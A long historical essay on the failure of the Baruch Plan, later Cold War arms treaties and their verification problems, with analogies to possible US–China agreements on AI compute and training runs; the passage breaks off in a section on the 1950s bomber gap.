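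| Veto | not discussed | none on punishment | applies to everything |
| American bombs | given up in a late stage, with no date | given up in a late stage, with no date | destroyed within three months |

Only the United States had bombs to destroy, so Gromyko was asking it to disarm alone and trust that the controls would follow. The Soviet side conceded during the talks that nobody could guarantee a second agreement on controls. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians believe the Soviets expected a refusal and made the proposal for propaganda, and perhaps to learn more about the American programme.

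### Who would give up what, and when

Baruch wanted the controls to be working before the United States gave up its bombs. Lilienthal's consultants had left out a timetable because they thought it would imply distrust of the Soviets, but Acheson's committee made them add one. Vannevar Bush argued that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and relied on the bomb, so giving up the monopoly in a single step would leave the Soviet army superior. Groves wanted the stages spelled out to show where Americans would stand "if someone suddenly doublecrossed them". The consultants agreed reluctantly, fearing that somebody else would write a worse version.

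The Acheson–Lilienthal report was vague about timing. The international authority would begin by surveying the world's uranium, because it had to find the mines before it could own them. It would take over plants later, on a schedule that diplomats would negotiate. In a covering letter, Acheson's committee said that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when it made the offer, or even when the authority started work. The president would decide later when to stop.

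Baruch added almost nothing to this timetable. The Americans would release enough information for the talks to make sense, and more once countries had ratified a treaty. They would dispose of the bombs when the safeguards were good enough. Soviet diplomats kept asking when that would be but never got a date. Truman told Baruch in July that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm against it. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, asked why the Americans should keep making bombs through most of the process.

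Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, thought the Soviets had a point. On 23 July, at Truman's request (Truman Library, 1946), he sent the president a long letter about relations with Moscow. *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence* (Wallace, 1946) listed what other countries could see the Americans doing. They were spending $13 billion on the armed forces, building long-range bombers, looking for air bases over half the globe, and testing atomic bombs at Bikini less than a month after Baruch's speech. Wallace asked how Americans would feel if the Soviets had the bomb and the United States did not.

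In a passage that Zaidi and Dafoe quote, Wallace wrote that the Soviets had only two cards to play: the Americans did not know how far Soviet atomic science had got or how much uranium and thorium the Soviets had. The United States held bombs, working factories, bombers and bases. Yet it was asking the Soviets to show both cards immediately, after which it would decide "whether we want to continue to play the game". Wallace wanted a treaty with a "definite sequence of events".

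When the letter became public in September, Baruch called Wallace's account of his plan "misinformation or complete distortion", according to the notes on *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt* (1946). Wallace answered that Baruch's inflexibility had caused the deadlock. By then Truman had dismissed Wallace after Byrnes complained from a conference in Paris that Wallace was undermining him.

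Baruch had a partial defence, because he wanted the treaty to fix the order and timing of the stages in advance, which would have legally bound the United States to continue. But the version that the UN commission later adopted let the commission decide when one stage was complete and the next could begin, and the Soviets could count on only one friendly vote there besides their own. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, because the United States could have stopped partway, having given up little. I think Wallace was right about how the plan would have worked in practice, even if he was unfair about the wording.

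A simple calculation shows why neither side would go first. Suppose each government gains 100 from a completed agreement and loses 200 if it goes first and the other does not follow through. If *p* is the probability that the other side follows through, going first is worthwhile when 100*p* is greater than 200(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above two-thirds. Neither government trusted the other that much. The usual remedy is to split the exchange into small steps, which limits how much either side can lose at once. If that cut the possible loss to 20, a 17 percent chance of follow-through would be enough.

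Small steps toward international control were difficult in 1946. If foreign surveyors had mapped Soviet uranium, the Soviets could not have taken the information back. The Americans could have given up their bombs a few at a time, but that would have shown how few they had, which they were trying to hide. The uranium survey was also risky for the Americans, since it might have exposed Groves's secret purchases of ore.

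### The vote and the long decline

The 12-member UN commission spent much of the summer and autumn waiting for a committee of scientists to decide whether control was technically possible. Meanwhile, the Soviet position became slightly more flexible, at least in public. David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center, 2020) traces the change through cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov.

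On 12 October Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, wrote to Molotov and to Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the bomb project. He complained that the Soviet Union was conducting a "passive defense" and appeared to oppose any kind of checking. On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. The next day Molotov attacked the Baruch Plan at the United Nations as a way to preserve the American monopoly, and warned that the other side might acquire atomic bombs of its own, "and perhaps something else".

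On 7 November Molotov cabled Stalin that the Americans were criticising the Soviet proposals for leaving out international control. He suggested adding permanent control within the Security Council system, with special bodies for inspection. Stalin agreed two days later, commenting only that inspection of ordinary arms reductions should be separate from atomic inspection, because it would be temporary and atomic inspection would be permanent. In December a committee of the General Assembly unanimously passed a general resolution on arms reduction that contained most of Molotov's wording.

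On 30 December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The abstentions meant the plan would fail, because the report went next to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. Five days before the vote, Soviet physicists in Moscow had achieved their first chain reaction.

The Security Council sent the matter back to the commission in March 1947. That year the Soviets accepted periodic inspections of declared atomic plants but not permanent inspectors, and they offered almost nothing on how to find hidden plants. American officials thought this amounted to checking the accounts. The Soviets also proposed that the control body decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases". Wu thinks the Americans could have moved the argument away from the veto by asking what those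 cases were, but they held to Baruch's original terms.

By the middle of 1947 even Oppenheimer had lost hope, and he urged Baruch's successor, Frederick Osborn, to withdraw from the talks. The commission rejected the Soviet proposals in April 1948 and admitted the next month that it was deadlocked. In November 1948 Soviet diplomats received instructions to oppose national quotas on atomic production unless a ban on weapons came first, according to the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. The talks stopped a year later, after the Soviet test.

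### Whether Stalin would have accepted anything

The simplest explanation is that Stalin wanted a bomb and would have refused any agreement that stopped him from getting one. His crash programme was already under way when he agreed to set up the UN commission, and he expanded it a few weeks later. This fits Holloway's reading of the cables, which is that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely, but that this doesn't mean they thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. Stalin also wanted to deny the Americans any political benefit from their monopoly, so it made sense to criticise Baruch while making a reasonable-sounding counteroffer.

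Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". This does not settle why the plan failed, though people usually quote it as if it did. Gromyko was giving his opinion of Stalin, not reporting a decision he had witnessed, and he added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. If Stalin expected the US to keep its bombs, he would have refused the treaty even if he had wanted a world without them.

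The cables are also tactical, concerned with what to say at the United Nations in the last months of 1946, after Baruch had presented his terms. In them Stalin approves inspection on paper, which carried no risk for him while the Americans refused to disarm first. Nothing in them suggests he ever considered slowing the bomb project. I think the evidence makes it likely, but not certain, that he would have refused any real offer.

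### Whether the Americans wanted a refusal

Some historians blame Washington. Zaidi and Dafoe cite Shane Maddock for the view that Baruch deliberately designed his plan as an "obvious propaganda ploy". They also report that by mid-1946 Truman's government had lost whatever hope it had and was mainly trying to make sure the Soviets got the blame. Oppenheimer later called the plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". Nic Lewis, a historian at Los Alamos whom Summerscales interviewed, says it was "pretty well accepted" that the Soviets would reject the inspections and sanctions.

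Baruch may have expected the Soviets to refuse without wanting them to. He fought for his version inside the government, and his wish to abolish all weapons was grandiose but doesn't sound like a trick. Wu's account suggests that, from late 1945 onwards, American officials worked out what would be safe for the United States and hardly discussed whether the Soviets could accept it. This was less sinister than a ploy but nearly as harmful. Even the consultants, who sincerely wanted agreement, said very little about what the Soviets could accept. According to one historian whom Wu quotes, they believed that joining their plan would cause a revolution in Soviet society, which Stalin is unlikely to have wanted.

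American officials also had less reason to want an agreement as time went on. By January 1947 the country had demobilised so far that, in the disarmament historian Bernhard Bechhoefer's opinion, Soviet acceptance would have left it "naked". The American offer could have been sincere even if officials were relieved when the Soviets rejected it.

American overconfidence made this worse. One of Baruch's advisers recorded Byrnes saying that the Russians didn't know much about atomic energy. James Conant had gone to Moscow and learned nothing, so the Americans assumed there was nothing to learn. Officials who believed this saw no need to improve their terms.

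### Why inspectors frightened Moscow

Soviet leaders had a good military reason to keep foreigners out. An international survey of uranium, followed by inspection of the plants, would have given American planners the list of targets they lacked. Skobel'tsyn warned in 1946 that any international authority would probably be American in practice. The ten votes for Baruch's plan would not have reassured him.

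The Soviets were also hiding weakness. The historian Adam Ulam, whom Wu quotes, argued that Stalin's government treated Western ignorance of its real condition as one of its greatest assets. Foreigners who travelled freely would have seen how badly the war had damaged the country and might have concluded that it could not resist pressure. They might also have encouraged people who disliked the regime.

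This explanation fits Soviet behaviour in 1947 rather well. Soviet diplomats accepted periodic visits to declared plants but refused permanent inspectors and searches, to protect whatever they had not declared. A government that planned to cheat would have taken the same position. The offer therefore cannot show whether Stalin feared attack or simply wanted a bomb, though he probably had both motives.

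One historian has suggested that the Americans might have gained more access by accepting Soviet control of Eastern Europe, which would have made Stalin feel safer. Wu says nobody can prove or disprove this. Accepting Soviet control would also have meant openly abandoning the Poles, Czechs and Hungarians, and in 1946 American voters would probably have punished any president who did that.

### Too late or too early

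The plan may have failed because it came too late. By June 1946 the Soviets had spent ten months building an industry around the bomb, and powerful men such as Beria had staked their careers on it. The Americans also consulted the British and Canadians before they approached Moscow, which may have looked like a conspiracy. But the Soviets had restarted atomic research during the war, while they were allied with the United States and Britain. If the offer had come in the autumn of 1945, the Soviet programme would have been smaller, but Stalin would still have made the decision.

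Others think the offer came too early. Wu and Ferguson both think the Soviet Union would not negotiate from a weaker military position. A ban in 1946 would have removed the threat of American atomic attack but left the Soviets with no bomb and no experience of building one, while the Americans kept what they had learned. *Wallace Again*, a newspaper report in Papers Past, says Wallace thought Moscow might prefer to stall until it caught up, but he wanted to try for an agreement anyway.

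Both explanations may be true. The best time to make an offer, before the Soviets committed themselves to a bomb, was also when they were furthest behind and had the most to fear from an unequal agreement.

### Four obstacles or one

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was *overdetermined*, which means that it had more causes than it needed, so that removing any one of them would not have produced an agreement. They doubt that better-informed or better-organised policymaking in Washington would have made the difference. They describe the changes that might have worked as "distant counterfactuals", meaning ways in which history would have had to be very different:

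- The Soviet Union settles for being the junior power. One historian speculates that this might have happened if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945.
- The two countries have fewer conflicting interests in Europe and Asia, because the Soviets want to expand less or the Americans mind it less.
- They are roughly equal in both ordinary and atomic forces, which makes a balanced bargain easier to find.
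- Their leaders think much further ahead, or are far more afraid of an arms race.
- The United States stops the Soviet programme by attacking it or by threats.

Calling the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined" can make it look more inevitable than it was. The plan's chance of success depended on whether the obstacles to it were independent. Suppose there were four, all of which had to give way, and each had an even chance of doing so. If they were independent, the chance that all four would give way was one in sixteen, or about 6 percent. If distrust caused all of them, they would tend to give way together, and the chance could be close to 50 percent.

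Zaidi and Dafoe accept that the obstacles affected one another. Distrust made the inspections look like spying, made each side unwilling to go first, and made Baruch insist on punishments. Henry Stimson had believed roughly this when he proposed a direct offer to Moscow in September 1945. But Stalin's distrust was older than the American bomb. His agents had spied on the Manhattan Project while his allies were sending him tanks and food, so one generous offer would probably not have changed his mind.

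### Whether Stimson's offer would have done better

A direct offer to halt work on both sides, as Stimson proposed, would have avoided most of the disputes of 1946, because there would have been no vote at the United Nations and much less to argue about in the stages of the plan. Oppenheimer also came to think it was a mistake to rely on the United Nations without approaching the top Soviet leaders directly.

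But Stimson had left out inspection, so the Americans would have had no way to know whether the Soviets had stopped. Zaidi and Dafoe call the proposal ill thought-out for this reason. The proposal would probably have failed in Washington too. Senator Arthur Vandenberg and other members of Congress repeatedly made Truman promise to release no atomic information until there were adequate safeguards. Public support for international control also fell whenever a pollster's question mentioned the secrets of the bomb.

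The closest thing to a real test of Stimson's proposal was the Moscow meeting of December 1945, when Byrnes approached the Soviets directly. They quickly agreed to a UN commission, but Stalin kept speeding up his bomb programme. This is evidence against the proposal, though it is not conclusive, because Byrnes offered only talks and the Americans kept making bombs.

Soviet records from the autumn of 1945 could improve on this. The most useful find would be a paper in which Stalin or Molotov considered how to respond if the Americans offered to stop production. Orders to Beria to prepare for a pause, or to hide the work from a future agreement, would be nearly as useful. The cables that Holloway describes come from a year later, when the Soviets were answering Baruch. Even a complete archive might contain no such documents from 1945, because the Soviets had not yet received an offer and may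 not have prepared an answer.

I suspect Stalin would have welcomed Stimson's offer in public and kept building in secret. If so, the Americans would have lost some time. They were building so few bombs that they would have given up only a few by pausing for a year, though more scientists might have left Los Alamos. Failure would have done less harm than Stimson's opponents believed, but the offer was also less likely to work than he hoped.

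### What a leader can learn from it

Baruch asked the Soviets for information they could never take back, in return for an undated promise to give up the bombs. The failure shows that a leader should avoid such terms, even if avoiding them would not have been enough in 1946. A leader could begin with a step it can reverse. The United States might have stopped assembling bombs for six months while keeping the plants running, and resumed if the Soviets gave nothing in return. This would have met Groves's objection to shutting the plants.

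A leader should also set a date for its main concession, or at least a test that both sides can apply. A condition such as "when the safeguards are good enough" leaves the decision to whoever holds the weapons. The leader should not ask a rival for a promise that it would refuse to make itself. In 1948, two years after Baruch's speech, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee reported that all the great powers, including the United States, would oppose giving up the veto over the use of force.

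Lewis asks whether the world is now "in September 1945, for AI". If the United States offered China an agreement on frontier models, the equivalent of the uranium survey would be a register of large data centres. Inspectors would need one, but it would also help anyone planning the kind of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. China would still give up less by agreeing to a register than Stalin would have by agreeing to the survey, since satellites can already see the largest sites. China's secrets are more likely to be its smuggled chips and unreleased models. If the Americans asked to see those first, while their own companies kept training better models until some later, unspecified date, China would have the same reason to refuse that Wallace saw in 1946.

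## Arms agreements after the monopoly ended

In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether the United States should make an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. The United States had more than a hundred atomic bombs, while the Soviets had only just tested their first. Neither country knew how to make a hydrogen bomb. The United States therefore had a second chance to use a lead to bargain for an arms agreement, this time by offering not to build the hydrogen bomb.

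### The hydrogen bomb

The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, thought that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. It warned that using such a weapon would go much further than the atomic bomb towards exterminating civilians. None of the eight members at the meeting favoured an all-out effort. Six, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, wanted the United States to commit itself never to build the weapon, whatever the Soviets did. The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted it to invite other countries to make the same pledge.

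Fermi and Rabi thought such a pledge could work without inspectors. A country would have to test a hydrogen bomb to be sure it worked, and American aircraft had just detected a Soviet atomic test from thousands of miles away. If the Soviets cheated, the United States could retaliate with its atomic bombs. The pledge avoided most of the obstacles that had blocked the Baruch Plan. No foreign officials would enter the Soviet Union, and neither side would have to disarm first, because neither had a hydrogen bomb.

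Nobody suggested to President Truman that the two countries pledge not to develop the hydrogen bomb. He asked a committee of three whether to develop it, and their staff never studied a mutual pledge. Secretary of State Dean Acheson talked to Oppenheimer and Conant and couldn't see why the Soviets would hold back just because the Americans did. The three reported to Truman on 31 January 1950, in a meeting that took seven minutes. He asked, "Can the Russians do it?" They all nodded, and he told them to go ahead.

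McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that Truman was right not to give up the hydrogen bomb alone, but that his advisers had offered him too crude a choice, between building it as fast as possible and never building it. Bundy blamed secrecy for much of this. Truman wanted to decide before the public could argue about it, and the scientists who opposed the bomb kept quiet while its supporters lobbied the Pentagon and the White House.

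The Baruch Plan also made it awkward for the Americans to propose an agreement that didn't need inspection, because they had spent three years insisting on it. Oppenheimer warned the diplomat George Kennan that any plan less strict than Baruch's would cause too much dissent inside the government to be ready in time.

Vannevar Bush ran into the same difficulty when he revived the idea in 1952 as a member of a State Department panel on disarmament, along with Oppenheimer and Allen Dulles of the CIA. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) record him suggesting, on 6 May, that the United States promise not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviets promised the same. The United States would learn whether they kept their promise without needing inspections. An official objected that leaving out inspection would remove the core of the American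 argument. Bush had offered the idea only as an illustration, but the panel later recommended postponing the first test, partly to let the next president decide. By then the device was nearly ready. Robert Lovett, the defence secretary, wanted the idea dropped and any papers about it destroyed. The test went ahead three days before the November election.

Bundy had been the panel's secretary, so he was not a neutral judge, but he claimed only that it was a mistake not to ask Stalin, not that Stalin would have agreed. The physicist Herbert York, whose work he cites, had calculated that the United States could have done nothing until the first Soviet thermonuclear test and still have caught up in time. In a memorandum quoted by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), the physicist Hans Bethe denied that the Soviets could have reached a usable weapon simply by developing what the spy Klaus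 Fuchs told them in 1946. If York and Bethe were right, the offer would have been fairly safe. Bundy admitted that it was much riskier politically, because a president who held back and then saw the Soviets succeed would have suffered terribly for it.

### Three treaties, 1963 to 1972

The superpowers signed three major arms agreements between 1963 and 1972. The American warhead totals in the table are official, and the Soviet ones are later estimates by American researchers.

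| | Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | SALT I, 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American warheads | 28,100 | 29,600 | 26,500 |
| Soviet warheads | 4,200 | 9,400 | 14,500 |
| American advantage | 6.6 to 1 | 3.1 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| What it limited | nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | the spread of bombs to other countries | long-range missile launchers and missile defences |
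| How each side checked | its own detection equipment | international inspectors, in countries without bombs | its own satellites |

Talks on a test ban had begun in 1958 but stalled over underground explosions. Seismographs could not always distinguish a small one from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. Early in 1963 they were asking for seven visits a year and the Soviets were offering three. That July the two governments left underground tests out of the treaty and finished it with Britain in ten days.

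The United States and the Soviet Union both had reasons to sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned all nuclear tests except those underground. It reduced radioactive fallout, which had been turning up in children's milk, and both countries hoped it would hinder China, which had not yet tested a bomb. The Americans had more experience of testing underground, so they expected to keep their lead in warhead design. The Soviets had recently tested their largest bombs, and the treaty let them go on building as many warheads as they liked. China refused to sign and tested a bomb in the open air the next year.

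The United States and the Soviet Union both backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to get them and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, the countries that had them promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The Soviets mostly wanted to keep the bomb out of West German hands, and the Americans abandoned a plan for a jointly manned NATO nuclear fleet to get the treaty. The treaty did not require either superpower to dismantle warheads or admit inspectors.

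The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced two agreements. An interim agreement froze missile launchers for five years. The United States could keep 1,054 on land and have up to 710 on submarines, and the Soviet Union could keep about 1,600 on land and have up to 950 on submarines. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty let each side defend only two sites, with 100 interceptors at each, so that neither could hope to stop a retaliatory attack. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them.

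The Soviets got more launchers, recognition as an equal, and a halt to missile defences, a field in which they feared American technology. The Americans stopped a Soviet build-up that they had no plans to match. They also kept their advantage in bombers, which the agreement left out, and in missiles with several warheads each. They had about 5,700 long-range warheads to the Soviets' 2,500. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, the historian John Maurer (2018) distinguishes three reasons for such agreements: disarmament, stability and advantage. He argues that President Nixon's government combined them in the ABM Treaty.

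### Why arms control is rare

Arms races are expensive, and two rivals could often reach the same balance more cheaply by agreement. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) attributes the rarity of such agreements to a *transparency–security trade-off*. Inspection can ease the fear of cheating, but inspection strict enough to prove compliance may also expose a state to attack, as the Soviets feared in 1946.

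They put it in a mathematical model. Leaving out a discount for future gains, a country will keep a deal that involves no inspection if

chance that cheating comes to light × value of the deal

is at least

chance that cheating succeeds × gain from the new weapons − cost of trying.

Suppose that a country has a 10 percent chance of secretly building a weapon in a given period, that the weapon would be worth 100 to it, and that trying costs 2. Not counting the deal, an attempt is worth 10 − 2 = 8 on average. A successful attempt comes to light anyway, so the rival only needs to detect failed ones. If keeping the deal is worth 20, the country will comply if its rival has at least a one-in-three chance of catching a failed attempt. If the weapon were worth 200, the rival would need an 89 percent chance.

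Inspectors can raise that chance, but they may also learn things that would help their own government attack. Suppose this makes breaking the deal and attacking worth an extra 15 to that government. It will then keep the deal only if it gets 15 more out of it, which leaves just 5 to reward the inspected country. That country could gain 8 by expelling the inspectors and arming, so the deal fails however good the inspectors are.

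The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is probably the best example of an early bargain. The United States was building a fleet that might have overtaken Britain's, and gave up much of it in return for equality with Britain and five tons for every three of Japan's. The treaty limited the large warships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy without any inspection, because the ships took years to build and nobody could hide one.

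The governments that had agreed to limit their navies failed to limit aircraft. Civilian factories could quickly switch to making bombers, so any limit would have needed inspectors, and the British did not want inspectors to see how badly prepared they were. One minister feared exposing "the bareness of the cupboard". Japan abandoned the naval limits in the 1930s.

In a grimmer example, Coe and Vaynman write that Saddam Hussein's Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and the offices that would have had to open their files also handled Saddam's personal security. American officials took the obstruction as proof that he was hiding weapons.

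Satellites eased the trade-off for missiles. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' missiles and bombers, with inspectors in the factories. The Soviets refused, and Coe and Vaynman found that American officials privately decided they couldn't accept inspectors either. By SALT I the Americans had dropped the demand for inspectors. Their satellites could photograph silos and submarines but not the missiles inside, so the negotiators limited launchers rather than missiles.

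The comparison between 1964 and 1972 can't separate the effect of better satellite pictures from the effect of a changed balance of forces, because both favoured an agreement. American satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1960, but by 1972 the pictures were better and officials had more confidence in them. The Soviets also had far more missiles by then, whereas a freeze in 1964 would have left them behind.

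A better test came in the 1980s, when the superpowers negotiated over medium-range missiles carried on trucks. Satellites could easily miss these, so both sides needed inspectors. The Americans first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in American factories. They designed an X-ray device for the gate of a Soviet missile plant that could measure part of a missile in its canister, revealing little beyond whether it was a banned type. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty followed in 1987. The Soviets later complained that the machine had recorded images a few centimetres larger than allowed.

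### Parity, inspection and fear

The Soviets signed the 1963 test ban treaty with less than a sixth as many warheads as the Americans, which counts against the conclusion some people draw from the Cold War that a weaker power won't sign until it has caught up. But the treaty let them keep building warheads. A year later they refused a freeze that would have locked in their inferiority, and they accepted limits on launchers in 1972, when they had more launchers than the Americans. So a follower may well sign while it is behind, as long as the agreement leaves it room to catch up. It also helps if the follower already feels safe. By 1963 the Soviets could do the United States terrible damage, which they could not do when they rejected Baruch's terms.

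Japan accepted permanent naval inferiority in 1922, though it resented this and eventually left the agreement. An essay in War on the Rocks finds that rivals have reached arms agreements in both tense and calmer times, but it still recommends preserving parity.

Inspection was the most consistent obstacle. In all three treaties of 1963 to 1972, the superpowers avoided sending inspectors to each other's territory and dropped whatever they couldn't check from a distance. But being easy to check wasn't enough to produce an agreement. The Americans didn't propose a ban on testing hydrogen bombs in 1950, though it would have been at least as easy to check as the 1963 test ban.

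Fear after the Cuban missile crisis probably explains the timing of the 1963 test ban treaty. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and within nine months they had set up a direct line between Moscow and Washington and agreed to the test ban. Fear made both leaders more willing to settle for a partial ban, but the Soviets still refused to accept seven inspections a year. It also doesn't explain SALT I, which came almost ten years later. Fear after Hiroshima was at least as great but led to no treaty.

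Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that a change of leader or social unrest at home can also make an agreement more likely, because rivals become less sure what to expect from each other. States that expect to be cheated may then take a risk on a treaty with intensive inspection. The INF Treaty, which Mikhail Gorbachev signed less than three years after taking power, fits this argument well.

### What inspectors could count in AI

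AI looks more like the aircraft of the 1920s than the battleships of the 1920s, because civilian and military work can use the same chips. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) finds some such overlap in almost all technology. Some of the things an AI treaty might limit are much easier to count than others.

| What a treaty could limit | How a rival could check | How far the method had got by late 2026 | How a cheat could get round it |
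|---|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | satellite pictures of buildings, cooling and power lines | outside researchers already use it | smaller or disguised sites |
| Numbers of chips | factory output, sales records, checks on each chip's location | Nvidia has developed optional location software | smuggling, old stocks |
| Training runs | tamper-resistant records from the chips, which inspectors test by repeating part of the run | research designs and small trials | false records, unregistered chips |
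| Research ideas | interviews, whistleblowers, spies | no reliable method | keeping quiet |
| Copies of a finished model | searches of computers | no reliable method | a portable drive |

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less shows that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. This could show that a chip sold to Singapore is not in Beijing, provided that nobody has tampered with it, but it doesn't show what the chip is doing.

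The size of a training run helps inspectors somewhat. California's AI safety law covers models whose training takes more than 10²⁶ calculations. If chips run at 40 percent of their top speed, a site with computing power equal to 81,000 Nvidia H100s, like Huawei's in Inner Mongolia, would need about five weeks for a run of that size. A secret site a tenth as big would need about a year. With Nvidia chips it would use around 11 megawatts, no more than many ordinary data centres, so satellite images might not reveal it, but spies and informers would have a year to find it. However, training methods keep improving, and if a cheat needed only a tenth as much computing to train an equally capable model, the secret site would also finish in about five weeks.

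SALT I limited missile launchers because satellites could count them, so both sides put more warheads on each missile. By 1979 the Americans had about 9,000 long-range warheads and the Soviets about 5,000. A treaty that limited the number of AI chips would push companies to get more from each chip, which they already try to do. Such a treaty could still be worth having because it would slow the largest projects, but its limits would need regular tightening.

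To check a training run, inspectors would have to go inside the data center, where a company would worry that they might copy its model or methods. A device could reduce that risk by revealing only the fact being checked, as the American X-ray machine did. In one design, chips keep sealed records of the model at intervals during training. A computer that both governments trust then repeats a few randomly chosen stretches of the training and reports only whether the results match. Each government would have to believe that the other had not tampered with the chips or the checking computer, and repeating a calculation exactly on thousands of chips is difficult. As of late 2026, there was no arms agreement on AI, so no government had used these methods to check one.

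### A detailed proposal

*AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes an agreement called Plan A. Its six writers, who include former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, present the plan as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, the race to superintelligence ends in either human extinction or permanent rule by a few people.

In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, and nobody builds superintelligence until 2040. The main terms are:

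- Companies publish all their AI research, so that governments can see what everyone is doing.
- Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders and then advance slowly together.
- The countries deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", roughly meaning that each could wreck the others' computing power if they broke the agreement.

Plan A addresses some of the obstacles to arms agreements in the Cold War. It creates parity instead of waiting for it, so no side resents being behind. Publishing the research also makes inspections less threatening, because inspectors have fewer secrets to steal.

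But these terms would require the United States, as the leader, to give up almost all its research advantage, although it would still have more chips. The AI Futures Project answers that whoever wins the race won't have much of a lead anyway, and probably wouldn't use it to slow down for safety. This argument will not persuade a president who expects a long American lead.

Openness could also help a cheat. A secret project could use everything the others published while withholding its own discoveries, and it would need fewer chips as published methods improved. Inspectors can count data centres, but nobody can prove that a laboratory has published all its ideas. The plan therefore relies on limits on computing power to make hidden research less useful.

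The threat to destroy computing power has the same weaknesses as the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, and by the 2030s hospitals and banks may depend on the data centres too. An agreement in 2029 could also come too late, because the AI Futures Project expects companies to build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years. It admits that the deal in the scenario arrives "only in the nick of time", and wants a similar agreement much sooner.

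### American and Chinese talks in autumn 2026

On 20 September 2026, US and Chinese officials preparing for a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed something far smaller, a channel for raising concerns over AI, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive, as official Chinese reports usually do.

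At the summit later that week, the two presidents agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) describes the dialogue as covering both risks and benefits, alongside a channel for AI incidents. According to the White House, the leaders also agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

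The incident channel resembles the direct line of 1963 more than it resembles any of the treaties. Neither government has to reveal or give up much to set one up, and it could be very useful if an AI system attacked something by accident and the victim suspected a deliberate attack. The Moscow–Washington line opened the same summer as the test ban, which is mildly encouraging. But Stalin agreed in December 1945 to set up a commission on atomic energy while he was speeding up his bomb programme, so a government's willingness to talk is weak evidence that it will accept limits.

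By mid-November, Trump and Xi publicly disagreed over AI rules. Euronews published *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) on the 19th, less than two months after the summit. Xi risked little by calling for cooperation while Trump was refusing it, much as Stalin risked little by approving inspection in 1946. An American offer to limit the largest training runs in both countries would better test what Xi would accept, but Trump would first have to want to limit American companies.

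## The bomber gap and the missile gap

Arms agreements work only if each side knows roughly what the other has. The American government badly misjudged Soviet strength twice in the 1950s, first in long-range bombers and then in long-range missiles.

### Ten bombers at an air display

In 1954 American analysts expected the Soviets to have about 100 heavy jet bombers by the middle of 1959. Within two years they had quadrupled their estimate, largely because of a new aircraft that NATO called the Bison. At an air display in Moscow in 1955, the Soviets apparently flew the same ten Bisons past the reviewing stand in different formations. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, American observers thought they had seen at least 20. Because part of any air force is always under repair, they concluded that the Soviets might own 40, when there were probably only ten. That July the Soviets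 also showed three of another heavy bomber, the propeller-driven Bear.

In March 1956 the American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviets would have 400 Bison and 300 Bear bombers in service by mid-1959. They thought that about 815 Soviet bombers, counting smaller ones on one-way missions, could then take off in a first attack on the United States. They admitted in the same document that they lacked the evidence to be confident, and described the figures as forces "which the USSR could acquire, and which we believe it is likely to acquire". They thought the buildup was likely because they reasoned that Soviet leaders would want to be able to destroy American nuclear forces and would need bombers to do it.

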